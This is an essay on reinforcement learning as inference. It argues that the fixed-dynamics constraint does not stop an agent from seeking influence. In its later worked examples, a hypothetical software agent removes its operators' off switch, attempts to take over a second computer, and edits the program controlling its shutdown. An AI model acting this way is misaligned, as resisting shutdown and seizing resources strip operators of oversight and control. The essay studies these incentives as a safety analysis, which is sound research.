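# Does limiting an agent to choosing actions stop it from changing its environment? The fixed-dynamics constraint in reinforcement learning as inference

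## Background: agents, environments and reinforcement learning as inference

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act. An agent is anything that chooses actions, usually a program or a robot, and its environment is whatever those actions affect. After each action, the environment moves into a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Control as inference restates this problem in terms of probability. One assumes that the agent did well and works out which actions probably led to that result, instead of searching for the actions that earn the most reward.

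This formulation allows the agent's predictions of how the world responds to shift in a favourable direction along with its choice of actions. Researchers normally prevent this with the fixed-dynamics constraint, which holds those predictions equal to the agent's model of the environment so that only its behaviour can vary. On a quick reading, the constraint looks like a safety property, because an agent that can vary only its own actions would seem not to change its environment.

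### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. Suppose a cleaning robot faces the door of a meeting room. The *state* is whether the door is open, closed or locked. The robot has three *actions*: push, turn the key and wait. The *transition dynamics*, written p(s'|s,a), give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. For example, the door sticks, so a push opens it from the closed state with probability 0.5.

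| Door now | Robot pushes | Robot turns the key | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open half the time, otherwise still closed | Locked | Closed |
| Locked | Locked | Closed | Locked |
| Open | Open | Open | Open |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so how the door came to be closed makes no difference.

The *reward* r(s,a) is a number for each state and action, here −1 for every step that begins with the door closed or locked, and 0 once it is open. The robot's *policy*, π(a|s), is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always push" is a policy, and so is "push with probability 0.7, otherwise wait". A *trajectory*, written τ, is a whole run of states and actions, such as closed, push, closed, push, open. Its probability is a product:

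p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

For a robot that starts at the closed door and always pushes, the run just given has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, because the starting state and the policy contribute only factors of 1. The learning problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that discounting is equivalent to adding a 1 − γ chance, at every step, of moving to a final state with no further reward, so leaving γ out loses little generality.

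### Two ways to change an environment

Some factors in that product belong to the environment and the others to the agent, but the ordinary phrase "changing the environment" doesn't distinguish between them. It can mean changing the transition rule p(s'|s,a), by rewriting entries in the table, or changing which states occur while the table stays the same.

The robot starts with the door closed and has three steps. If it pushes every time, the door ends up open with probability ⅞. If it turns the key and then pushes twice, the door is certain to end up locked. Every entry in the transition table is the same in both cases. Yet someone waiting in the corridor to get in would surely say that the robot that turned the key had changed something.

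The *state distribution*, meaning how likely each state is at a given time, depends on the policy as well as the dynamics. If an agent can reach a state in which two actions lead to different next-state probabilities, switching from one action to the other changes the state distribution. If there were no such state, the table would have identical columns and the agent's choices could not affect any later state.

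Researchers have studied both kinds of change, mostly in separate literatures. *Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a setting where actions can change only the agent's state. It adds "model-changing actions", which replace the transition rule but carry a penalty. For example, a robot crossing a fast river can manoeuvre in the current, where it will probably get swept away, or it can lay stepping stones, which change the odds for every later manoeuvre. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) had already proposed optimising the policy and the environment's settings together.

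*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where a learner's own behaviour changes the data it encounters. A news recommender causes such a shift when it changes its users' interests, whereas a crash-prediction program trained on summer data does not cause the shift it encounters on snowy roads. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. A newly learned policy may reach situations that its training data barely covered, but this alone is not evidence that the dynamics have changed.

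Whether the dynamics are "fixed" depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. Suppose the state of the meeting-room door were only "open" or "shut", with the lock left out. Turning the key would then change the transition rule, by cutting the chance that a push works from ½ to 0. If the state includes the lock, turning the key is an ordinary action under an unchanged rule. Lu and colleagues use this by stacking one decision process on top of another, so that the transition rule of the lower one becomes the state of the upper one.

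### Success as evidence

Inference usually runs from evidence back to causes: the street is wet, so it probably rained. To turn planning into inference, something has to play the part of the wet street. Control as inference invents it. For each time step there is an *optimality variable* O, which equals 1 if the step went well and 0 if it did not, with

p(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a)).

For the robot, a step at the closed door has reward −1, so it "succeeds" (O = 1) with probability e⁻¹, about 0.37, while a step at the open door succeeds with probability 1. The planner doesn't measure O. It assumes that O = 1 at every step and infers the trajectory from that assumption.

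The exponential can seem to come from nowhere, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is frank that it is a modelling assumption, picked because it makes the answer come out as a known form of reinforcement learning. What it buys is simple bookkeeping. Probabilities of success multiply across steps, so the exponents add, and Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | O=1 throughout) ∝ [p(s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …] × exp(total reward of τ).

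The bracketed factors come from the environment. The formula has no policy term because Levine starts with an agent that chooses among its actions uniformly at random, then conditions on the evidence. Rewards must also be at most zero, because exp(r) is a probability and can't exceed 1. This doesn't limit which problems the formula covers as long as rewards have a maximum, since subtracting that maximum from every reward gives an equivalent problem.

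Say the robot could reach the room by either of two deterministic routes, with total rewards of −2 and −5. Before any evidence, the routes are equally likely. Given success, the route with reward −2 is e³ times as probable as the other, roughly 20 to 1, so the robot should expect to be on it about 95% of the time. If it now draws its route from these probabilities, it has made a plan using only conditioning. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) describes this inference from the agent's point of view, where the agent assumes it has acted optimally and infers which actions it took.

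The leftover 5% remains because this procedure maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The method is therefore called *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would change the odds from 20 to 1 to about ten trillion to one, and as the multiplier grows, the policy approaches the usual reward-maximising one.

For a task with many steps, one computes the probability, for each state and action, that every step from there on succeeds, starting with the last step and working backwards. The policy then gives each action a probability in proportion to that number. Levine shows that the logarithms of these numbers behave like the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning, which score how much reward to expect from a given point. With deterministic dynamics, the match to standard planning is close. A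 sticking door complicates this because success is evidence about the door as well as the robot, and pushes that happened to work are over-represented among the successful runs.

### KL divergence and variational inference

To say how far such a shifted belief has moved, one needs a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

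KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are equal and positive otherwise.

Take the sticking door. The model p gives a push an even chance, and an optimistic prediction q puts the chance of its opening at 0.9. Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

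Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so the KL divergence depends on their order, unlike an ordinary distance. The order matters most when p gives an outcome zero probability. The table gives zero probability to a locked door opening on a push, so if q gives that outcome any positive probability, KL(q‖p) is infinite.

*Variational inference* uses this measure to approximate a target distribution p that is hard to compute, such as the distribution of trajectories given success. Three door positions and three actions can be combined into more than 10¹⁹ sequences over twenty steps. The backward calculation avoids listing them all for the door, but it needs a table, which a robot that sees the world through a camera doesn't have. Variational inference instead searches a simpler family of distributions for the member q with the smallest KL(q‖p).

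The choice of family can strongly affect the answer. For example, if one switch controls two lamps and is on half the time, the lamps are both on or both off with equal probability. Suppose q must treat the lamps as independent. Any such q that leaves either lamp uncertain gives some weight to "one on, one off", which never happens, so its divergence is infinite. The best fits are certainty that both lamps are on and certainty that both are off, and each has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. This certainty comes from the restriction to independent lamps rather than from evidence about them.

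In practice the KL divergence from the target is itself hard to compute directly, and the search goes through an identity:

ln p(O=1) = [average of ln p(τ, O=1) − ln q(τ), over trajectories drawn from q] + KL(q(τ) ‖ p(τ|O=1)).

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the bracketed term, called the *evidence lower bound*, lowers the divergence by the same amount. In Levine's version, q(τ) is a chain like the trajectory probability given earlier, with a starting state, a policy q(a|s) and *predicted dynamics* q(s'|s,a). Whoever sets up the calculation must decide which of these may vary in the search, and the fixed-dynamics constraint is one such decision.

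### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have long known a special case of control as inference, in which steering a linear system at quadratic cost is mathematically the same problem as Kalman smoothing, which reconstructs a hidden path from noisy measurements. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) recounts this result and describes work from 1988 onwards that looked for good decisions by running inference on influence diagrams, which are graphs of choices and chance events. That approach scaled poorly to decisions over many steps. Millidge traces the modern line to a 2003 paper by Attias on planning by probabilistic inference, followed by Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. Meanwhile, Todorov and Kappen developed what became KL control, which penalizes the agent for moving the world away from its uncontrolled course, and Ziebart worked out the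 maximum entropy version in 2010. Levine's 2018 tutorial brought these strands together in one notation. More recently, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) places the probability distribution over whole policies instead of over trajectories.

### Influence-seeking and the question

*Influence-seeking* means choosing actions because they give the agent more control over later states. Whether an action counts depends on the agent's reason for choosing it. A robot that locks the meeting room at six because it was told to affects the world but isn't seeking influence. If it keeps the key because whoever holds it decides who gets in tomorrow, it is seeking influence, even if it doesn't care about keys or doors for their own sake.

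Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied the term to patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, and worried that a wide variety of goals could lead a trained system to behave this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "influence-seekers" more narrowly, for one kind of AI system in a family that also includes reward-seekers. The definition above concerns the reason for an action and applies to any kind of system. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the underlying idea that power is useful for a very wide range of final goals and finds at least some truth in it. Tarsney adds that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring unless one knows the agent's goals.

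*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) states the fixed-dynamics constraint as the assumption that the agent "believes it has no control over the dynamics except through action". A reader worried about influence-seeking could easily read this as reassurance. The paper does not present it that way, and nobody seems to have defended that reading at length, so the case for it has to be reconstructed. It is still fair to ask whether an agent that must predict the world's responses exactly as its model has them, and can adjust only its choice of actions, has any less reason to keep the key.

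## What fixing the dynamics does in the mathematics

### Three terms in one objective

The evidence lower bound compares a trajectory's probability under the model, success included, with its probability under q. With p(a|s) for Levine's uniform action prior, the two are

p(τ, O=1) = p(s₁) × p(a₁|s₁) × exp(r(s₁,a₁)) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

q(τ) = q(s₁) × q(a₁|s₁) × q(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Suppose the agent knows its starting state, so that p(s₁) and q(s₁) cancel. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns both products into sums, and one can then sort the terms by kind. Each exp(r) becomes a plain reward. Each pair of action factors becomes ln[p(a|s)/q(a|s)], and the average of this over actions drawn from q is minus a KL divergence. The transition factors pair off in the same way. The result is

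lower bound = expected total reward − action divergence − state divergence.

The *action divergence* is KL(q(a|s) ‖ p(a|s)) and the *state divergence* is KL(q(s'|s,a) ‖ p(s'|s,a)). Each is averaged over the states and actions that q predicts, then summed over time steps. Millidge and colleagues use these names in their comparison with active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. For agents that can't observe the state directly, they also include a fourth term, which favours states that give clear observations. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) derives the three-way split and calls the divergences "action complexity" and "state complexity".

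With a uniform prior over n actions, the action divergence equals ln n minus the policy's entropy, so keeping it small keeps the choice of actions random. This is where the entropy bonus in maximum entropy reinforcement learning comes from. The state divergence is the corresponding penalty, in nats, for predicting environment responses that differ from those in the model.

The sticking door shows why an agent might accept that penalty. Suppose the robot stands at the closed door with two steps left, and pushes. It receives a reward of −1 for the current step, then 0 for the last step if the door has opened and −1 if it hasn't. Under the model, the push has an even chance of opening the door. The table compares four predictions and omits the action divergence because it is the same for all of them.

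| Predicted chance that the door opens | Expected reward | State divergence | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.500 | 0 | −1.500 |
| 73% | −1.269 | 0.111 | −1.380 |
| 90% | −1.100 | 0.368 | −1.468 |
| 99% | −1.010 | 0.637 | −1.647 |

The accurate prediction scores −1.5. Predicting 73% scores higher because it adds 0.231 of reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.111. At 99%, the penalty exceeds the gain. A procedure that is free to vary q(s'|s,a) will settle on 73%, even though the door has not changed. The fixed-dynamics constraint rules out every row except the first, which is the accurate prediction.

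### Two backups

A *backup* is the rule that computes an action's value from the values of the states it may lead to. Let Q(s,a) be the value of action a in state s, and V(s) the value of state s. In both versions of the method, V(s) = ln Σ p(a|s) exp Q(s,a), summing over actions, and the policy picks each action with probability p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The two versions differ in how they treat the next state.

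With free dynamics, exp V(s') is the probability that every step from s' onwards succeeds. Averaging over the next states that the model allows, multiplying by exp(r) for the current step and taking the logarithm gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln E[exp V(s')].

With fixed dynamics, Levine works backwards from the last step. There the agent has only its policy to adjust, and the best trade between reward and entropy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(r). Putting that policy back into the objective leaves one number for each state, its value V. The step before must then weigh its own reward and entropy against the average of V under the model's transitions, which gives

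Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')].

So the whole difference is whether one averages before or after exponentiating. It isn't obvious that this has anything to do with optimism, but the following identity makes the connection:

ln E[exp V] = max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) }.

To prove it, let Z = E[exp V], the average under the model p, and define a tilted distribution q\*(s') = p(s') exp V(s') / Z. Writing out the divergence of any q from q\* gives KL(q‖q\*) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[V] + ln Z, which rearranges to

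E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) = ln Z − KL(q‖q\*).

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*, so the maximum is ln Z. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of planning on a general form of this identity.

The free-dynamics backup is therefore the value of a state to an agent that can choose the distribution over next states but loses one unit of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the true dynamics. The tilted distribution q\* is also what Bayes' rule gives for the next state conditional on success. Researchers call this *optimistic inference*. For the door, the weights are ½ × e⁰ for open and ½ × e⁻¹ for closed, which gives the 73% probability of open in the table.

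The more the agent stands to gain from an outcome, the further the prediction shifts toward it. If the reward for the last step at a closed door were −3 instead of −1, the same calculation would give a 95% chance of the door opening. The robot would be more confident that the push works only because more reward depended on it, which we would call wishful thinking in a person.

The free backup is optimistic, but it can't exceed the value of the best next state that the model allows. An outcome with probability zero stays at zero, so a push still can't open a locked door. The two backups agree when every possible next state has the same value. This includes deterministic dynamics, where only one next state is possible.

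### A risky action

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe one gives −3. The risky one gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9.

With free dynamics, the value of the risky action is ln(0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰) = ln(0.10004), or about −2.30, which is higher than −3. The predicted chance of the good outcome is 0.1/0.10004, which is above 0.999. With fixed dynamics, the value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The table assumes a uniform action prior and no rescaling of the rewards (a "temperature" of 1).

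| | Free dynamics | Fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the risky action | −2.30 | −9 |
| Predicted chance of the good outcome | 99.96% | 10% |
| Chance of choosing the risky action | 67% | 0.25% |
| Average reward the agent predicts | −1.00 | −3.01 |
| Average reward it receives | −7.01 | −3.01 |

The gamble succeeds one time in ten for both agents. Conditioning on success changes what the free-dynamics agent predicts, and hence what it does, but not the actual odds. Fixing the dynamics therefore doesn't remove any power over the outcome, because the free-dynamics agent never had any.

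The severity of the bad outcome hardly affects the optimistic agent's value. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the fixed-dynamics value would drop from −9 to −900, while the free-dynamics value would change by less than a thousandth. The penalty for shifting the dynamics toward an outcome of probability p is at most −ln p nats, which is 2.3 for one chance in ten and only 13.8 for one in a million, however bad the alternative.

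Larger rewards make this worse. Multiplying them all by ten puts the safe action at −30, while the free value of the risky action stays at −2.30, so the agent gambles almost every time. With fixed dynamics, the safe action is worth −30 and the risky one −90, so the agent almost never gambles.

When rewards are small, the two methods can be hard to tell apart. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* considers a choice between two actions that each pay either 1 or 0. If their chances of paying are 0.9 and 0.1, the paper's formulas give the better action a probability of 68.5% when the reward received is exponentiated, as in free-dynamics inference, and 69.0% when the expected reward is exponentiated. An experiment with rewards on that scale would probably not reveal the problem.

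The optimistic agent would be right if O were a real event and exp(r) were its probability. The risky action would then succeed about 10% of the time and the safe one about 5% (e⁻³), so someone who cared only about success should choose the risky action. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) propose taking the event literally in this way, so that a designer specifies which event the agent should bring about instead of a total reward. Usually, though, the designer does mean the rewards to add up, in which case O is only a device for setting up the calculation and a reward of −10 stands for real damage. Even Fu and colleagues give each of their rules a second, variational derivation, which they recommend when the dynamics are stochastic.

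### How the literature justifies the constraint

Levine describes free-dynamics inference as assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with even a little of that control would reasonably use it to remove "unlikely but extremely bad outcomes". In the case above, the bad outcome was the likely one, and it still disappeared from the predictions. Agents have no such control in most practical problems, so Levine warns that the resulting policies can end in disaster, and forces the predicted dynamics to match the model's.

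Levine also gives a practical reason for fixing the dynamics. Computing an objective that contains the state divergence requires the transition probabilities, which many reinforcement learning algorithms never learn. These algorithms only collect samples of what happened after each action. When the predicted and prior dynamics are equal, their logarithms cancel, and an agent can estimate the remaining terms from its own experience. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, optimises an objective of this kind.

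Millidge and colleagues assume that the agent believes it can't control the dynamics "except through action". They defend this assumption on similar grounds, arguing that without it the agent would typically become risk-seeking. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* adds that separate predicted dynamics lead to risk-seeking if the agent doesn't actually have the control over its environment that they imply. So the argument is that an agent shouldn't assume control it lacks.

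The words "except through action" matter because, in a Markov decision process, action is the only way an agent can affect anything. The robot shut someone out of the meeting room by turning the key, which is an action, so the constraint leaves that ability intact. The constraint removes only the supposed power to make a push succeed by expecting it to.

Korbak, who works on AI control at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same flaw in a forum comment. The maximisation runs over the environment's dynamics as well as the policy, so the agent in effect assumes that an optimal next state will always occur, however unlikely it is. This description slightly overstates the effect when the stakes are small, as the 73% in the door example shows. Korbak treats the flaw as a planning bias and draws no conclusion about safety from removing it.

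### Structured variational inference

Ordinary Bayesian conditioning on success would revise both the policy and the dynamics, but the constraint lets only the policy change. Levine finds this "a bit unsatisfying" from the standpoint of graphical models, then shows that it is an instance of a known technique, *structured variational inference*, which limits the search to distributions with a chosen structure. Here that structure is the chain q(τ) with its transition factors copied from the model. Only the policy factors are left to fit, and fitting them gives exactly the fixed-dynamics backup. The same method can impose other restrictions, for example that the policy sees only part of the state.

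People usually restrict the family of distributions to make a calculation feasible, and accept the loss of accuracy, but here the loss is intended. In the risky-action case, ln p(O=1) is −2.59, and the bound reaches it exactly when the dynamics are free. The best bound with fixed dynamics is −3.69, so the fitted distribution is 1.10 nats from the true posterior. Yet acting on this less accurate approximation gives an average reward of −3.01, compared with −7.01 for the exact one.

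*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) observes that control as inference fixes the dynamics and optimises only the policy, which turns a conditioning problem into a control problem with a KL penalty. One then solves this control problem by dynamic programming or repeated policy improvement. The paper contrasts this with methods that only condition, by imitating the successful runs of an existing policy.

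The choice of family can also bring the optimism back. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that are uncertain about the transition probabilities. The state divergence still vanishes under Levine's structured family, but a *mean-field* family, which treats the unknown probabilities and the sequence of states as independent, lets the predicted dynamics shift towards high-value next states again. An engineer who switched to the mean-field family for convenience could therefore reintroduce the optimism without changing the reward or the model.

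### Causal entropy and the price of luck

Ziebart had dealt with the problem by 2010 with the principle of maximum *causal* entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of both the transitions and the actions. Causal entropy includes only the uncertainty in each action, given the states and actions up to that moment.

Leaving out later states changes the entropy. Suppose the robot is at the closed door, undecided between waiting and turning the key. If the door is locked one step later, the robot must have turned the key, so given the full record of states the action has no entropy. Causal entropy conditions only on what had happened by the time of the choice, when the robot was still undecided, so it is positive. The same restriction keeps an agent's choice of a gamble from depending on how the gamble turns out. Fu and colleagues report that the free-dynamics backup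 agrees with the causal-entropy one only when the dynamics are deterministic. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls optimistic inference a "known challenge" and credits Ziebart's framework as a principled foundation for connecting control to inference.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind derive the constraint differently. They observe that "planning as inference" has meant several different calculations, which all maximise the average logarithm of the model's dynamics and rewards plus some amount of entropy, but differ in which entropy they include. Ordinary "marginal" inference includes the entropy of actions and transitions together, while finding the single most probable trajectory includes none. They prove that planning should include the entropy of the transitions given the actions, but not the entropy of the actions. The transition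 entropy is needed because it combines with the logarithm of the dynamics to form the state divergence. Without it, an agent would be penalised for every unpredictable transition, even when it had predicted the probabilities correctly.

Correcting the optimism requires a parameter λ in addition to this accounting. The parameter multiplies the rewards inside the exponential and divides the result outside it, so the value of an action is (1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward. In the matching objective, the state divergence is divided by λ. Each nat of that divergence therefore lowers the objective by 1/λ units of reward, and this penalty for assuming lucky outcomes grows as λ shrinks. For the risky action above, the formula gives the following values.

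| λ | Price of one nat of luck | Value of the risky action | Predicted chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.23 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 1 | −2.30 | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 10 | −8.41 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 100 | −8.95 | 11% |
| Towards 0 | Unlimited | −9 | 10% |

The safe action has a value of −3 at every λ, so the ranking of the two actions flips at a λ of about 0.77. As the penalty for departing from the model grows without bound, it exceeds any reward the agent could gain by departing, so the agent chooses q(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a) even without the constraint. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that, with an entropy bonus for the policy, the solution in this limit is the same as Levine's. In their simulations too, the older kinds of inference worked well for planning only where the dynamics had little randomness.

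I find no sign that anyone still disputes the correction.

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) restate the planning entropy as a correction added to the standard variational objective. Rawat's survey for economists new to the field sets out both backups and the move from one to the other within a page. Rawat calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

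### What the correction leaves in place

The entropy term remains after the correction and has its own side effects. Rawat notes that the objective gives every action some probability, including catastrophic ones. In the risky-action case, for example, the gamble has a probability of 0.25%, so the agent would take it two or three times on average in a thousand such choices.

In a second example from *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, an agent chooses between two actions. One ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other gives no reward and either ends the episode or, with probability ρ, returns the agent to the same choice. If ρ is 0, an agent with an entropy bonus takes the unrewarded action 27% of the time. If ρ is 0.9, solving the paper's equation gives 78%, because every return to the choice is another chance to collect the bonus. The dynamics are fixed for each value of ρ. The paper's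 own method, which infers a distribution over whole policies from their expected rewards, gives 27% for every value of ρ.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, raise the more basic objection that exp(r) takes no account of *epistemic* uncertainty, which is the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The resulting "posterior" therefore isn't what a Bayesian would believe about which actions are best. For example, an agent has epistemic uncertainty if it doesn't know whether pushing a door opens it half the time or hardly ever. If it knows that a push works half the time, its remaining uncertainty about the outcome is due to chance.

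Their example is a chain of L states. At each one the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state always gives the same reward, either +1 or −1, and the agent starts out thinking both equally likely. A single visit would show which it is. But the average of +1 and −1 is zero, so an agent of the control-as-inference type values leaving and going on almost equally, and chooses each with a probability of about one half at every state. The expected number of episodes before it reaches the end grows at least in proportion to 2^L, so each extra state roughly doubles the wait. An agent that takes its own uncertainty into account when planning goes straight to the end in the first episode. Each action in the chain has only one possible result, so the two backups are the same and fixing the dynamics can't help.

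The objection also shows that the constraint only requires the agent's predictions to match its own model, which may be wrong. Suppose the model gave the risky action a 90% chance of the good outcome when the true chance was 10%. The fixed-dynamics value would be −1, and the agent would take the risky action 88% of the time, with a state divergence of zero.

### The safety reading

Levine describes an agent that is "allowed to influence its dynamics" and a fix that will "explicitly disallow this control". Out of context, this sounds like a limit on what the agent will do to the world. The argument for that reading goes as follows.

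1. An agent that plans by inference can improve its objective only by adjusting its policy or its predicted dynamics.
2. The fixed-dynamics constraint makes the predicted dynamics equal to the prior dynamics, so the agent can adjust only its policy.
3. An agent that can adjust only its policy takes its environment as given and does not try to control it.
4. An agent that does not try to control its environment does not seek influence.

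Conclusion: an agent under the fixed-dynamics constraint does not seek influence.

Premise 1 follows from the decomposition of the objective, and premise 2 is the definition of the constraint. Premise 4 is nearly true by the definition of "influence-seeking". The mathematics supports only a narrower claim than premise 3, that the agent takes the *transition rule* as given.

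## Why an agent with fixed dynamics can still seek influence

A chess player can't change how a knight moves but still spends the game trying to control the board. Premise 3 doesn't account for this kind of influence. Planning under fixed rules consists largely of finding actions that bring about the states one wants.

The agent can still seek influence because the backup Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] includes the value of the next state. The constraint fixes the probabilities used to average over next states, but it does not limit which states the agent values. If the robot can expect more reward tomorrow when it holds the key, V is higher in the states where it holds the key, which raises Q for keeping it. The state divergence stays at zero because the robot correctly predicts what keeping the key will do.

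### Deciding for oneself or leaving it to chance

The fixed-dynamics constraint can even make control more valuable to the agent. Suppose two outcomes are possible, worth 0 and −3. In one situation a robot chooses between them, and in another a fair coin decides. Both backups treat actions the same way, so the robot's own choice is worth ln(½e⁰ + ½e⁻³), or −0.64, under either one. The free-dynamics backup applies the same formula to chance, so the coin flip is also worth −0.64 and the robot has no reason to prefer choosing for itself. The fixed-dynamics backup averages the two outcomes and gets −1.5 for the coin flip, so a robot that uses it would give up as much as 0.86 of reward to make the choice itself.

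### An agent with an off switch

Suppose a software agent has ten steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step it works. After every step there is a 10% chance that its operators switch it off, after which it earns nothing. Plan A is to work and leave the switch alone. The agent is still running at step k with probability 0.9^(k−1), so its expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51. Plan B is to spend the first step removing the switch, which earns nothing, and then work the other nine steps for a total of 9.

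With fixed dynamics, each plan's value is its expected total reward. With free dynamics, plan A's value is ln E[exp R], where R is the total reward. The agent has a 39% chance of working all ten steps, and exp(10) is so large that this case alone brings the value to 9.05. The shorter runs raise it to 9.12. The table assumes that the agent chooses once between the two plans, which have equal prior probability, at a temperature of 1.

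| | Free dynamics | Fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Value of plan A (leave the switch) | 9.12 | 6.51 |
| Value of plan B (remove the switch) | 9 | 9 |
| Predicted chance of working all ten steps under plan A | 94% | 39% |
| Chance of removing the switch | 47% | 92% |
| The same, with all rewards multiplied by ten | 0.01% | Almost 100% |

The free-dynamics agent slightly prefers to leave the switch alone because it predicts that nobody will use it. Fixing the dynamics corrects that prediction, and the agent then removes the switch about twice as often. The example doesn't depend on a careful choice of numbers, since the agent prefers to leave the switch alone with free dynamics and to remove it with fixed dynamics for any shutdown chance between about 2.4% and 11.3% per step.

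The reward function has no term for the switch. The agent removes the switch because a running agent earns more reward than one that is off, and this is influence-seeking as defined earlier. Plan B does earn more reward, so the agent isn't making a mistake.

In other situations, the constraint reduces influence-seeking. Suppose plan C is to try to take over a second computer in the first step. The attempt works one time in ten, after which the agent earns 2 in each of the remaining nine steps. Otherwise the operators notice and switch the agent off before it has earned anything. Plan C has an expected total of 1.8, but its free-dynamics value is 15.7. Given a choice between A and C, the optimistic agent attempts the takeover 99.9% of the time and the constrained agent 0.9% of the time. So the constraint discourages attempts to gain control that will probably fail, but it encourages reliable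 ones, which would probably concern a designer worried about influence-seeking more.

### When the agent can change the rules

Whether an action modifies the dynamics depends on what the modeller has put in the state, as the lock on the meeting-room door showed. One might defend a weaker version of premise 3, which says only that the agent leaves the transition rule alone, but whether that version holds depends on the same modelling choice. The same applies to Levine's description of the constrained agent as "only allowed to modify the policy, and not the dynamics".

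Suppose the robot can oil the sticking hinge, which raises the chance that a push works from 0.5 to 0.9. If the state records whether the hinge is dry or oiled, oiling just moves the robot from "closed, dry" to "closed, oiled". The same construction works for any rule that an agent can alter. If θ stands for whatever the rule depends on, the complete state is the pair (s, θ), and

P(s', θ' | s, θ, a) = p(s' | s, a, θ) × p(θ' | s, θ, a).

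The left side is a fixed transition rule, and changing θ is an ordinary move within it.

A robot under the fixed-dynamics constraint will oil the hinge when doing so lowers its expected total penalty. Suppose each step in front of the closed door carries a penalty of 1 and the door swings shut after every passage. Oiling takes one step and reduces the average number of pushes needed to open the door from 2 to 1.11. For a single passage, oiling first takes 2.11 steps on average instead of 2, so it isn't worthwhile. For two passages, it takes 3.22 instead of 4. Ignoring the entropy bonus, a robot that expects to use the door twice will oil the hinge, and its state divergence will stay at zero. The calculation would be much the same for an agent deciding whether to edit the program that operates its off switch.

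If the modeller leaves θ out of the state, the agent can't plan to change it to help with later pushes. It may still change θ by accident, and its predictions will then be wrong. This gap in its knowledge gives it no reason to avoid changing θ. Once the state includes everything the agent could change, the remaining fixed rule is something like the laws of physics, which the agent can't change.

### How much control is available

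*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect later states, whatever the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take the definition from earlier work by Salge and colleagues. For a horizon of n steps, it is

empowerment(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₙ₊₁),

starting from s₁ = s. Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of nats that the actions reveal about the final state, and the maximum is over all ways of randomising the actions. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*, which is the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line. In this case the sender is the agent and the line is the environment. If every action has a certain result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach.

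At the locked door, turning the key leads to "closed", and pushing or waiting leads to "locked". These two outcomes give the robot a one-step empowerment of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At the closed door there are three outcomes, but the robot can't reliably produce "open", and its empowerment is 0.81 nats. Once the door is open, every action leaves it open, so the empowerment is zero.

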